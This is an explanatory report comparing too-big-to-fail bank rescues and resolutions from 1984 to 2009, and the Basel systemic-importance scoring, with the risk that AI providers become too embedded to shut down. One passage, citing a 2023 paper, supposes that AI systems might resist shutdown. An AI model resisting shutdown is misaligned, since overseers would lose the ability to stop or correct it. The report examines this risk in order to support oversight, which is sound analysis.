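# Too-big-to-fail banking as a precedent for AI systems too costly to shut down

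## What too big to fail means, and the two ways an AI provider can fail

A firm is too big to fail when its closure would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. The idea comes from banking. In testimony to the commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis, Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, attributed this status to a firm's size, complexity, connections to other firms and critical functions. A critical function is a service, such as handling payments, whose sudden loss would harm people or firms beyond the provider's own customers and investors. Bernanke argued that governments rescue such firms because a disorderly collapse would cost the economy far more than the rescue.

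Some people now say the same of AI companies, though they have different dangers in mind. How far the comparison holds depends on how banks fail.

### How a bank fails

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for much longer, for example in mortgages repaid over decades. Because of this mismatch, it never has enough ready money to repay every depositor at once (Danielsson, 2026, *Bank Runs and Deposit Insurance*). This does no harm on an ordinary day, because few depositors ask for their money back.

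Take a bank with assets of 100, of which 10 is cash and 90 is loans. It owes 95 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 5 is equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before anyone else loses a penny. The bank is solvent, since it owns more than it owes. Now a rumour goes round and depositors ask for 25 in one afternoon. The bank has become illiquid: its assets would in time cover all its debts, but it cannot pay what people want now and can find nobody to tide it over. (Whelan (2025), in *Liquidity and Solvency*, takes this definition from Patrick Honohan's report on the Irish banking crisis.)

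To get the missing 15, the bank sells loans in a hurry. If buyers offer only 75 cents on the dollar, it must sell 20 of loans to raise 15. The loss of 5 wipes out its equity, though the bank was solvent a few hours earlier.

This is a run. Even depositors who knew the rumour was false had good reason to join the queue, because those who came late would hold a claim on a bank that the early withdrawals had ruined. Bernanke therefore described fears of a run as partly self-fulfilling, and said a run can blur the difference between an illiquid firm and an insolvent one. The old remedy is for a central bank to lend the troubled bank cash against its sound loans, so that it does not have to sell them.

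A bank can also be insolvent while it still has plenty of cash. Whelan's example has 50 in cash, 100 in loans, 149 in deposits and 1 of equity. If the loans lose 2 in value, the bank owes more than it owns, but it could keep meeting withdrawals for a good while, and its depositors might notice nothing.

Insolvency is a much more common root cause of bank failure than illiquidity. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) drew on 160 years of American data and more than 5,000 failures, and found that banks' income and capital fell and their losses grew in the years before they failed, whether or not there was a run. Before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, creditors of failed banks recovered an average of 75 cents on the dollar, which suggests that most of the losses occurred before the banks closed. This inference is weaker if winding up the banks destroyed a lot of value, as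 Correia, Luck and Verner acknowledge. Government examiners who recorded causes of failure blamed runs or lack of cash in fewer than 20 of over 2,000 cases. The Great Depression is a partial exception. Emergency lending therefore relieves a shortage of cash but leaves most failing banks insolvent.

### Rescue, closure and resolution

The bank in the earlier example has assets of 100, debts of 95 and equity of 5. If its loans lose 8 in value, it owns 92 and still owes 95. Somebody has to bear the loss, and what the authorities do next determines who. In this example, the debts are 75 of deposits and 20 of bonds, which are loans to the bank from professional investors.

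| | Assets | Deposits owed | Bonds owed | Equity | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 75 | 20 | 5 | |
| After the loss | 92 | 75 | 20 | −3 | |
| Rescue: the state puts in 8 | 100 | 75 | 20 | 5 | Owners and taxpayers |
| Closure: a hurried sale raises 80 | 80 | 75 | 20 | none | Owners 5, creditors 15 |
| Resolution: bondholders give up claims of 8 | 92 | 75 | 12 | 5 | Owners 5, bondholders 3 |

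A rescue, or bailout, uses public money or guarantees to spare owners or creditors losses they would otherwise bear. Here the state pays 8 for new shares. Even if it ends up owning the whole bank, its shares are worth only 5, so it loses the 3 that the creditors would have lost. If the old owners keep some of the shares, taxpayers lose more.

In a closure, the bank stops trading and a liquidator sells its assets. Loans worth 92 inside a working bank will fetch less in a quick sale; the 80 in the table is only for illustration. At that price, creditors who rank equally would get about 84 cents on the dollar, and the total loss would grow from 8 to 20. Deposit insurance reduces the losses of small savers. The US insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), either pays them up to a legal limit or, more often, moves their accounts to a healthy bank, according to its *Resolutions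 Handbook*. When the FDIC paid insured depositors instead of moving their accounts, depositors above the limit often lost part of their money and waited a long time for the rest, according to the agency's history of its early decades.

Resolution is an official procedure for closing or restructuring a failing firm while its essential services continue and its investors bear the losses. In the example, the authorities cancel the old shares and cut the bondholders' claims by 8, writing off 3 and converting 5 into new shares, so the bondholders end up owning the bank. Depositors lose nothing and can use their accounts the next morning. This is called a bail-in. The authorities can instead transfer the business to a buyer, or to a bridge bank, which they run temporarily until they find a buyer. Smith (2026), writing from inside the Bank of England, explains in *Planning to fail* that resolution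 exists to keep the firm's critical functions going rather than to save the firm. Large banks prepare for it with living wills, which are plans for how the authorities could resolve them without a bailout.

Most banks need none of this machinery. Britain's authorities have plans for the failure of around 400 firms, and for the large majority the plan is insolvency, with insured depositors paid within a week, according to the Bank of England's *Who we are and what we do*. Only the biggest and most complicated banks can't be handled this way, because their closure would harm people who never dealt with them. A company whose account is frozen can't pay its staff, including those who bank elsewhere. Other banks that lent to the failed one take losses. When it sells assets in a hurry, the price of similar assets held by sound institutions falls, and those institutions then lend less. Bernanke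 gave a similar account of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in 2008 disrupted markets, restricted credit and deepened the recession. Britain had no resolution regime that year, and its government put £137 billion of public money into the financial system, by the Bank of England's count.

### The analogy with AI

An AI provider is a company that develops AI models and supplies them to others as a service. Like a bank that is too big to fail, such a company could become deeply embedded in the work of hospitals, banks, software firms and government offices. The people with the legal authority and technical means to shut it down would then choose not to, because of the other services that would stop working.

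*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contained an early version of this idea. It compared future AI systems with the internet, which has no simple off-switch, and warned that growing dependence could make shutting them down disruptive or even impossible. The same passage also warned that AI systems might resist shutdown, and that campaigns for AI rights might make switching one off politically difficult. The banking analogy requires neither, because a bank can be too big to fail without resisting its regulator, as long as the regulator believes that acting against it would do too much damage.

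People can lose control this way without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) allows for this possibility, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a government that wants to turn off a model but can't accept the consequences has already lost some control, even if the model follows every instruction.

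Such dependence can arise without anyone planning it. Each customer picks the best model on offer, and since few companies make good ones, many customers end up depending on the same few. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British finance, describes a shared dependency that no single firm can see or fix by itself. But heavy use of AI does not automatically create this dependency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automation can make an economy more resilient if it has redundancy and reliable fallbacks. A fallback is an older model, a rival model or a manual procedure that can take over the work when a model goes out of service. What the banking analogy implies for AI depends mostly on how many users have a fallback and how well it works.

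### Running out of money and becoming dangerous

When politicians and central bankers call AI "too big to fail", they are usually concerned about financial failure. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*, reported that Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, had raised the question because of the scale of AI investment. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, worries about the debt behind the building boom and wants Congress to make clear that taxpayers will not cover the industry's losses. Neither concern involves a fault in the models.

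Other writers do not separate the two dangers. In The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?*, the law professor Frazier warns that the public would probably have to save the risk-takers if an AI company took "a financial tumble" or if its models proved badly flawed. He wants more rigorous testing before release, which would catch some flawed models but would not help a company that cannot pay its bills. He also wants public services to keep manual processes for emergencies, which would help in either case.

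A *financial failure* happens when an AI provider runs out of money while its models still work as intended. A *safety failure* happens when a model turns out to be dangerous or misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), whether or not its provider is solvent.

When an AI provider fails financially, its model is still worth keeping in service. The company may be illiquid, meaning its business is sound but it has no cash for this month's computing bill, or insolvent, meaning its income will never cover its debts. In both cases, the approach used for failed banks carries over fairly well. Shareholders and lenders take their losses, and a new owner takes over the model and keeps it running. This should be easier than with a bank in one respect, because a model is a set of files that another company can run if it has enough chips and the right staff.

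In a safety failure the same handover is a mistake, because the new owner would be running the same dangerous model with less experience of it. Resolution can aim to keep a failed bank's services running because those services are harmless, whereas a dangerous model's service causes the harm. Customers still need the work done, so continuity has to come from a fallback, but an older model from the same company may share the fault.

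The bank in the example has lost a fixed sum, 8, and much of the argument is over who pays. By contrast, the harm from a dangerous model depends on how long it keeps running, and much of it may fall on people who never agreed to use it. Governments may be tempted to spend too much to keep the company alive after a financial failure, and to do nothing after a safety failure.

The two kinds of failure may be hard to separate in practice. A safety failure can drive customers away and bankrupt the provider, whose creditors will then want the model to earn money again. A company short of cash has a motive to play down a fault in its main product. During a bank run, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether the bank is illiquid or insolvent. Similarly, an official with one alarming incident report may not know whether the fault lies in the model or in how a customer set it up. The distinction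 still matters then, because the official has to decide whether to keep the model running during the investigation.

The rescues and closures of 1984 to 2009 show when governments pay to keep a firm going, so they are relevant to financial failure. The value of the implicit guarantee, the unwritten expectation of a rescue that lets a firm borrow more cheaply and take more risk, is also relevant to financial failure, as is the question of whether AI companies already have such a guarantee. Systemic importance means how much a firm's failure would harm the rest of the economy, regardless of how likely that failure is. It matters for both financial failures and safety shutdowns, since a hospital that suddenly loses its model faces the same problem whether the cause was a bankruptcy or a safety order.

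The closest banking parallel to a safety failure is forbearance, in which a supervisor lets an institution keep operating although it no longer meets the conditions for doing so. The losses from forbearance are the best banking evidence on what happens when a dangerous system is left running. Only AI's own history can show whether users can bear a withdrawal, through cases where companies or governments switched models off. Resolution regimes, living wills and the continuity rules of other industries mainly deal with keeping a service going when its supplier runs out of money. For a dangerous model, they help only with moving users to something else.

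### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a term that has a mostly different meaning there than in banking. The European Commission's *Article 3* limits it to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The effects must be significant for the EU market or for matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights, and must be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

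EU financial law defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare this definition with the AI Act's. They object that the Act focuses on dangers within individual advanced models, whereas decades of research on finance focused on the connections between institutions. They expect the Act's computing threshold to miss small systems built deep into critical infrastructure and to catch large ones that few people rely on.

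Systemic risk, as the Act uses the term, is chiefly about what a capable model might do while it runs, while systemic importance is about what happens to everyone else when a provider stops. A newly trained frontier model with no customers could carry systemic risk under the Act, but its provider would have no systemic importance because nobody would be relying on the model. A modest model that routes ambulances across a country might fall below the Act's threshold, even though its sudden loss could kill people.

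## Why some banks were rescued and others closed, from 1984 to 2009

In May 1984 depositors were withdrawing their money by wire from Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Regulators rescued the bank, which brought the phrase "too big to fail" into common use. Over the next 25 years officials repeatedly had to decide whether to rescue a troubled bank, and they saved some and closed others.

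### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental more than doubled its assets between 1976 and 1981, to $45 billion, by lending heavily to companies, many in oil and gas. It had also bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. Illinois law stopped Continental from opening branches across the state, so it had few ordinary savers and borrowed from large investors, many of them abroad. Deposit insurance covered only $3 billion of its more than $30 billion in deposits, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010), a preliminary staff report.

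On 9 May 1984 Reuters asked Continental Illinois about rumours that it was heading for bankruptcy, and foreign depositors began to leave. By Friday the bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve. Over the weekend 16 banks arranged a $4.5 billion loan package, but the run continued (FDIC, *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*).

Almost 2,300 smaller banks had money in Continental. By the FDIC's count, 66 of them had placed more than their entire equity there, and another 113 had placed between half and all of it. Congressional staff objected that these figures overstated the danger because they ignored deposit insurance and what the small banks would have recovered from Continental's assets. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, replied that the small banks would probably still have lost more than $1 billion in total, enough to make some of them fail, and that a long liquidation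 would have frozen the rest of their money.

Regulators worried even more about large banks with similar bad loans, such as Manufacturers Hanover and Bank of America. They had some reason to worry, since a week after they announced the rescue, rumours about Manufacturers Hanover cut its share price by 11 percent in a day.

A 1950 law let the FDIC put money into a failing bank, regardless of cost, if it judged the bank "essential" to its community. The FDIC stretched "community" to cover the whole banking system. On 17 May it promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, although insurance covered deposits only up to $100,000. Together with a group of commercial banks, it supplied $2 billion of capital. Nobody would buy the bank, so in July the FDIC agreed to take over $4.5 billion of bad loans. It also put in $1 billion of new capital, acquired a claim to 80 percent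 of the shares and replaced the top managers.

The shareholders lost almost everything, while the creditors were fully protected. The FDIC had wanted to put its capital directly into the bank, but the terms of the parent company's debt prevented this, so even the parent's bondholders avoided losses. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion, roughly 3 percent of the bank's assets.

The FDIC had been testing a "modified payoff" at smaller banks, in which insured depositors got all their money and other creditors got only their share of what the agency estimated a liquidation would raise. It used this method 13 times in 1983 and 1984, mostly in the two months before Continental's crisis. The agency hoped to extend it to banks of every size, but the guarantee to Continental's creditors ended the experiment.

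In September a congressional committee asked C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, whether regulators would treat another large bank the same way. He conceded that they could not close any of the 11 largest and pay off only the insured depositors, though he said he wished they could. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this as a policy of not letting the 11 biggest banks fail. At the same hearing Representative Stewart McKinney said that the country now had "a new kind of bank", called too big to fail. The FDIC's historians consider "too big to liquidate" more accurate, since Continental's owners and managers had failed by any ordinary standard.

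### A stricter law and the firms outside it

In 1991 Congress told the FDIC to handle each failed bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lost money. Regulators could set this rule aside only if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. They needed approval from two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Fed's board, and the Treasury Secretary, who had to consult the president.

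The law changed how regulators treated ordinary bank failures. They left uninsured depositors unprotected in 19 percent of failures from 1986 to 1991, and in 62 percent from 1992 to 1994. But no bank with more than $3 billion in assets failed in the rest of that decade, so it remained unclear whether officials would follow the rule for a very large one.

The law also left out investment banks, which trade securities and raise most of their money from other institutions. The FDIC could not take one over. If an investment bank ran short of cash and found no buyer, it could go bankrupt or ask the Fed for help. Another provision of the 1991 law had widened the Fed's power under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act to make secured emergency loans to firms that were not banks.

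The Fed used that power in March 2008 for Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American securities firm. Bear had $400 billion in assets, more than $30 of debt for each $1 of equity, and a large business in risky mortgages. After the rating agency Moody's downgraded securities that Bear had sold, Bear's clients and lenders pulled out, and within four days it had nearly run out of cash.

On Friday 14 March 2008, the Fed lent Bear Stearns $30 billion through JPMorgan Chase, which agreed over the weekend to buy the firm. To make the purchase possible, the Fed lent $29 billion against a pool of Bear's mortgage assets, and JPMorgan agreed to take the first $1 billion of any loss. Bear's shareholders eventually received $10 a share, about a third of the price before that weekend, and its creditors got all their money.

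Officials defended the rescue of Bear Stearns by pointing to its 5,000 trading partners. They feared that these partners would suffer losses and that investors would then lose confidence in firms that merely resembled Bear.

### Lehman's last weekend

By September investors doubted Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with a similar business. Lehman had $639 billion of assets and about $26 billion of equity, according to stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, whose author worked on the official bankruptcy examination. A fall of just over 4 percent in the value of its assets would have made it insolvent, and few outsiders believed its property valuations.

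The government had already taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 6 September. These two companies owned or guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt. Congress had passed a law that July giving officials the power to support them, but there was no such law for Lehman.

On Friday 12 September 2008, executives of the largest banks met at the New York Fed to look for a private rescue of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. This had worked in 1998, when the Fed persuaded 14 firms to put $3.6 billion of their own money into Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund. This time the banks could not agree, and talks with two possible buyers failed. One of them, Bank of America, bought the investment bank Merrill Lynch instead. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September, leaving its shareholders and lenders with the losses.

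### How the damage spread

Lehman's failure hurt other institutions through *direct exposure*, meaning that they lost money they had lent to the firm. One was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund. Such funds make short-term loans to companies and governments, and they promise investors that they can withdraw $1 for every share. They looked like bank accounts but had no deposit insurance. According to Kacperczyk and Schnabl, $785 million of the fund's $65 billion in assets was Lehman's commercial paper, or short-term IOUs.

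That was only 1.2 percent of the fund. If the paper had been worthless, each share would still have been worth nearly 99 cents. But an investor who left early could hope for a full dollar, at the expense of those who stayed. If half the investors had got out at $1 a share, the others would have been left with less than 98 cents a share. On 16 September the fund announced that it could no longer pay $1 a share.

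Investors then pulled money out of other money-market funds, including some that had never lent to Lehman. This second channel, *loss of confidence in similar firms*, also hit the surviving investment banks. Borrowing from an emergency Fed facility for securities dealers rose from zero the week before to $59.7 billion on 17 September.

The third channel is the *fire sale*, hurried selling that lowers the price of assets other institutions hold. When investors wanted their cash back, money-market funds had to sell assets and stop making new loans. This spread the trouble to industrial companies that had relied on the funds to buy their commercial paper. Bernanke described how the trouble spread this way from Lehman to the car maker General Motors, in testimony reproduced by Crane Data, a news service on money-market funds. The Treasury guaranteed money-market funds on 19 September, and in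 October the Fed began lending to companies that could no longer sell their paper.

The insurer AIG got its emergency loan on 16 September, the same day as the Reserve Primary announcement, so the run on the funds did not cause its crisis. AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that worked like insurance on bundles of mortgages. When the bundles lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell, it had to hand cash to its trading partners as security. By September it had posted more than $30 billion. It had also lent out its life insurers' securities and invested the cash it got in return, putting $45 billion into mortgage securities that it could no longer sell. Early that month the borrowers wanted $24 billion back.

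AIG had over $1 trillion in assets, but its regulated insurance subsidiaries held most of the liquid ones, and the parent could not freely use them. As a result, falling mortgage prices had brought AIG close to failure before Lehman went bankrupt. Lehman's bankruptcy made private lenders even less willing to help and gave officials a recent example of the damage a large failure could do. The Fed lent AIG up to $85 billion and took the right to nearly 80 percent of the company. The government's commitments to AIG eventually passed $180 billion, according to Hester Peirce. AIG's shareholders lost most of their stake, while its trading partners collected what it owed them.

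### Could the Fed have saved Lehman?

Bernanke testified in 2010 that officials could have saved Lehman only by breaking the law. He said the firm had a "capital hole", meaning that it was insolvent, so it could not offer good enough security for the loan it needed. He said Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, agreed that the hole was too big. He argued that Lehman would have failed even with a loan, leaving taxpayers with tens of billions of dollars in losses.

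Whether Lehman was insolvent is disputed. Richard Fuld, its chief executive, denied it. The bankers who examined the firm the weekend before its bankruptcy thought it had overvalued its property, possibly by enough to wipe out its equity. *September 2008*, the chapter on the bankruptcy in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, records that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not say years later whether Lehman had been solvent.

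The economist Laurence Ball, in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), argues that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan that would have prevented its sudden bankruptcy. He and Bernanke could both be partly right. A firm with assets of 100 and debts of 105 is insolvent, but if 60 of those assets are sound bonds not pledged to anyone else, a lender can safely lend it 40 against them. In 2008 the law required good security for an emergency loan but did not require the borrower to be solvent. Insolvency was therefore a reason to doubt that a loan would save Lehman, but it did not make the loan illegal.

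The Fed's actions also weaken its claim that it had no legal authority to rescue Lehman. On the Sunday evening before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Fed widened the range of assets that securities dealers could pledge for its emergency loans. Two days later it lent to AIG. Bernanke said the cases differed because he thought AIG's insurance businesses were valuable enough to secure the loan.

Ball puts more weight on politics, and on officials' failure to foresee how much damage Lehman's bankruptcy would do. Paulson's chief of staff had written in an email on 9 September that he couldn't "stomach" a bailout and that the press coverage would be horrible. The email is evidence of reluctance at the Treasury, but not of the Fed's reasons. Bernanke insisted that he had expected a calamity, but admitted that officials had not fully anticipated the crisis in short-term money markets.

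Ball has the stronger case on the law. It is less clear what a loan would have achieved. Lehman might still have failed a few weeks later, but those weeks could have given officials time to find a buyer or wind the firm down slowly.

### Washington Mutual closes and Wachovia gets help

Regulators closed Washington Mutual on 25 September, ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy. The savings bank had $307 billion in assets, including many risky mortgages, and its failure remains the biggest of any bank in American history. The FDIC followed the 1991 rule and sold the deposits and assets to JPMorgan. Depositors kept all their money and the insurance fund paid nothing, but shareholders and bondholders took heavy losses.

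The closure of Washington Mutual itself went well. But Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest banking group, held even more mortgages of the same type, and its lenders could see what had happened to Washington Mutual's lenders. Two regular lenders refused it overnight credit that evening. Depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion the next day, and Wachovia told its supervisor that it could not pay the bills due on Monday. The FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis* describes the episode.

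Officials feared that losses on Wachovia's debt would start another run on money-market funds and frighten the foreign depositors on whom other American banks relied. So they used the exception in the 1991 law for the first time. Citigroup was to buy Wachovia's banking business and cover the first $42 billion of losses on a $312 billion pool of assets, and the FDIC would cover the rest. The government would not have imposed losses on Wachovia's creditors or shareholders.

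The plan never took effect. On 30 September the tax authority made it much easier for a buyer to write off an acquired bank's losses, and two days later Wells Fargo offered to buy Wachovia without the FDIC's help. The timing suggests that some of the government's support may have come through the tax system instead.

### Capital for the banking system

In early October, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which allowed the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion. Paulson had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but the Treasury soon used much of it to buy shares in banks. New equity, unlike an emergency loan, could cover the banks' losses.

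Within two months the Treasury had paid out $248 billion. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo got $25 billion each, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley got $10 billion each, and more than a hundred smaller banks took part. The Treasury bought preferred shares, which pay a dividend ahead of ordinary shares, along with warrants, which let it profit if share prices rose. It also used the programme to support AIG and the car makers. Meanwhile the FDIC guaranteed new bank debt and removed the insurance limit on many business accounts.

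Most of these banks' shareholders kept their ordinary shares, unlike Continental's, though the new capital diluted their stakes. Officials wanted healthy banks to accept the money alongside weak ones, so that taking it would not mark a bank as likely to fail. Citigroup and Bank of America needed further support in the following months, and together they received $90 billion of Treasury capital in total.

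### What the rescues cost

In *The financial crisis bailouts*, Lucas (2019) put the direct cost to taxpayers at $498 billion, though politicians often say the government got its money back. Much of the difference comes from measuring the cost at different times.

| | Fair-value cost, billions of dollars | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 311 | Cash profit of 58 by 2014 |
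| TARP | 90 | Cash loss of about 30 |
| Federal Housing Administration | 60 | 63 over the original budget |
| Federal Reserve lending | 21 | |
| FDIC guarantees | 10 | |
| Small Business Lending Fund | 6 | |

Cash accounting compares what the government paid with what it later received. The Treasury paid Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac $187 billion and had collected $245 billion in dividends by 2014, a cash profit of $58 billion. A fair-value estimate compares what the government paid with what an informed investor would have paid for the same return at the time of the rescue, before the outcome was known.

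Suppose the government pays 100 for shares in a failing bank. The bank has a 70 percent chance of recovering, in which case the shares bring in 110. Otherwise they bring in only 20. On average the government gets back 83. A private investor would pay less, perhaps 78, because the money arrives later and the bad result would probably come in a deep recession, when losses hurt most. The fair-value cost is then 22, the difference between what the government paid and what a private investor would pay. If the bank recovers, the cash accounts will show a profit of 10, even though no private investor would have taken the risk at that price.

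Lucas's method is better suited to judging a decision, because it counts the risk taxpayers took even if they later lost nothing. Her total is still rough. For TARP she started with a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $64 billion on the first $248 billion, about 26 cents per dollar, and applied the same rate to another $100 billion that she assumed officials expected to spend. She also counted the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages at below-market prices. If that is not considered a bailout, the total falls to $438 billion. Some economists think the government can bear risk more cheaply than private investors, which would also lower the figure. Lucas replies that taxpayers ultimately carry the risk, much as shareholders would.

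The estimate leaves out any benefits to the wider economy. Lucas cites a study by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, which found that TARP's help for large banks raised the value of their shares and debt by $131 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $25 billion to $47 billion. Across all the bailouts, the biggest direct winners were lenders without collateral or insurance, especially holders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac debt. China held $454 billion of long-term debt from American government-backed agencies in mid-2009.

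### Deciding over a weekend

Size alone does not explain which banks were rescued. Bear Stearns was rescued but Lehman, which was bigger, was not. Continental was rescued, while Washington Mutual, several times its size, was closed. Decisions also depended on market conditions, whether there was a buyer, and what powers officials thought they had. Regulators agreed to help Wachovia, which was much larger than Washington Mutual, but they had also seen how Wachovia's lenders reacted when Washington Mutual was closed.

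Officials had little time to decide. They guaranteed Continental's creditors eight days after the first rumours about the bank, and they decided what to do about Bear, Lehman and Wachovia each over a single weekend.

Officials also had poor information. In August 2008 the Fed did not know who Lehman's partners in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) were, or how much Lehman would owe them in a bankruptcy. This was partly because New York Fed staff were reluctant to request the contracts, since word of the request might alarm the market. A draft letter asking for the data was circulating in early September, about a week before Lehman failed.

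Officials also had no tested way to close a very large firm. A former FDIC official recalled that in 1984 the agency lacked the systems to pay Continental's depositors within a reasonable time. In 2008 staff were still planning a "playbook" for the failure of an investment bank when Lehman collapsed, and court proceedings in several countries then tied up its clients' money. The FDIC knew how to sell a failed savings bank, and Washington Mutual's customers barely noticed the change of owner. But the agency had no equally reliable way to stop the bondholders' losses from frightening lenders elsewhere.

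Governments therefore had to protect creditors to keep services running. The two are hard to separate in a bank because depositors are both customers and lenders, and the bank's other lenders can stop its business by refusing to renew their loans. Most of an AI provider's customers are not its lenders, so a government could in principle protect the customers alone if it had the legal power and a plan ready before the provider ran out of money.

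## How systemic importance is measured in banking, and how AI providers compare

In 2008 officials often had only a weekend to guess how much damage a firm's failure would do. Regulators now try to estimate this in advance. Every year the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, publishes a list of global systemically important banks, which must hold extra equity. The list is based on a score from the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries set common standards. No regulator publishes such a score for AI providers, although much of what it measures has a counterpart in their business.

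### The Basel score

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* lists five categories that each make up a fifth of a bank's score: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability (how easily other banks could take over its work) and complexity. The score does not measure how likely a bank is to fail, so two banks with the same business get the same score even if one is much closer to bankruptcy.

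Supervisors collect figures from about 75 of the world's largest banks and a few others. They divide each bank's figure by the sample total and multiply by 10,000, so a bank that handles 3 percent of the sample's payments scores 300 for payments. They average the indicator scores within each category, then average the five category scores. In the substitutability category, payments and custody (holding securities for clients) count twice as much as the other two indicators.

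Here is the calculation for an invented bank:

| Category | The bank's share of the sample total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | All loans, investments and commitments, 2.4% | 240 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims outside the home country, 3%; debts outside it, 2% | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to financial firms, 2%; borrowing from them, 2.6%; securities issued, 2% | 220 |
| Substitutability | Custody, 12%; payments, 9%; bringing new shares and bonds to market, 3%; trading, 1% | 500 (767 before the cap) |
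| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, 1.5%; assets without a reliable market price, 2.1%; securities for trading or sale, 1.8% | 180 |

The five category scores average 278, or 331 without the cap on substitutability. The Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that this category raised the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than intended.

A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its score determines how much extra equity it needs. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* expresses this surcharge as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The number of banks at each level comes from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest list.

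| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | none |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The invented bank is in bucket 2. If it has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €15 billion of extra equity. Without the cap, it would be in bucket 3 and need €20 billion.

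The Committee left the top bucket, bucket 5, empty on purpose. Moving up a bucket normally raises a bank's capital surcharge by half a percentage point, but JPMorgan's would rise by a full point if its score reached 530, the threshold for bucket 5. If a bank entered bucket 5, the Committee would add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5 percent, so that the largest bank would always face a higher surcharge for growing further. Bucket 5 is still empty, which fits the idea that the surcharge deters growth, but JPMorgan may have had other reasons not to grow into it. The surcharges do not stop every bank from becoming more systemically important. BNP Paribas, for example, moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3 in 2026.

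A score like this can miss a bank whose failure turns out to be systemic. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list, and American officials treated it as systemic only after it failed in 2023. Supervisors may use their judgement to add a bank, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely.

The scores are also relative, so if all the banks doubled in size together, no score would change. The BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks that hosts the Committee) notes that correcting one bank's data changes every bank's score. This is tolerable in an old industry that grows slowly. But AI is growing fast, and a score based on market shares could stay the same while customers became far more dependent on the providers. The cutoff would also be useless, since four providers of equal size would each score 2,500, several times as much as any bank.

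### The figures for AI providers

Anthropic is now the larger of the two biggest independent AI developers by revenue. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50 percent, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

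The companies also quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). But the two companies calculate the figure differently, as Pritchard (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*. Basel supervisors avoid this problem by giving every bank the same reporting instructions.

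More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74 percent of the company's revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest accounts brought in roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If any of those five build Claude, Anthropic's model, into their own products, its loss would affect people who do not know they use it.

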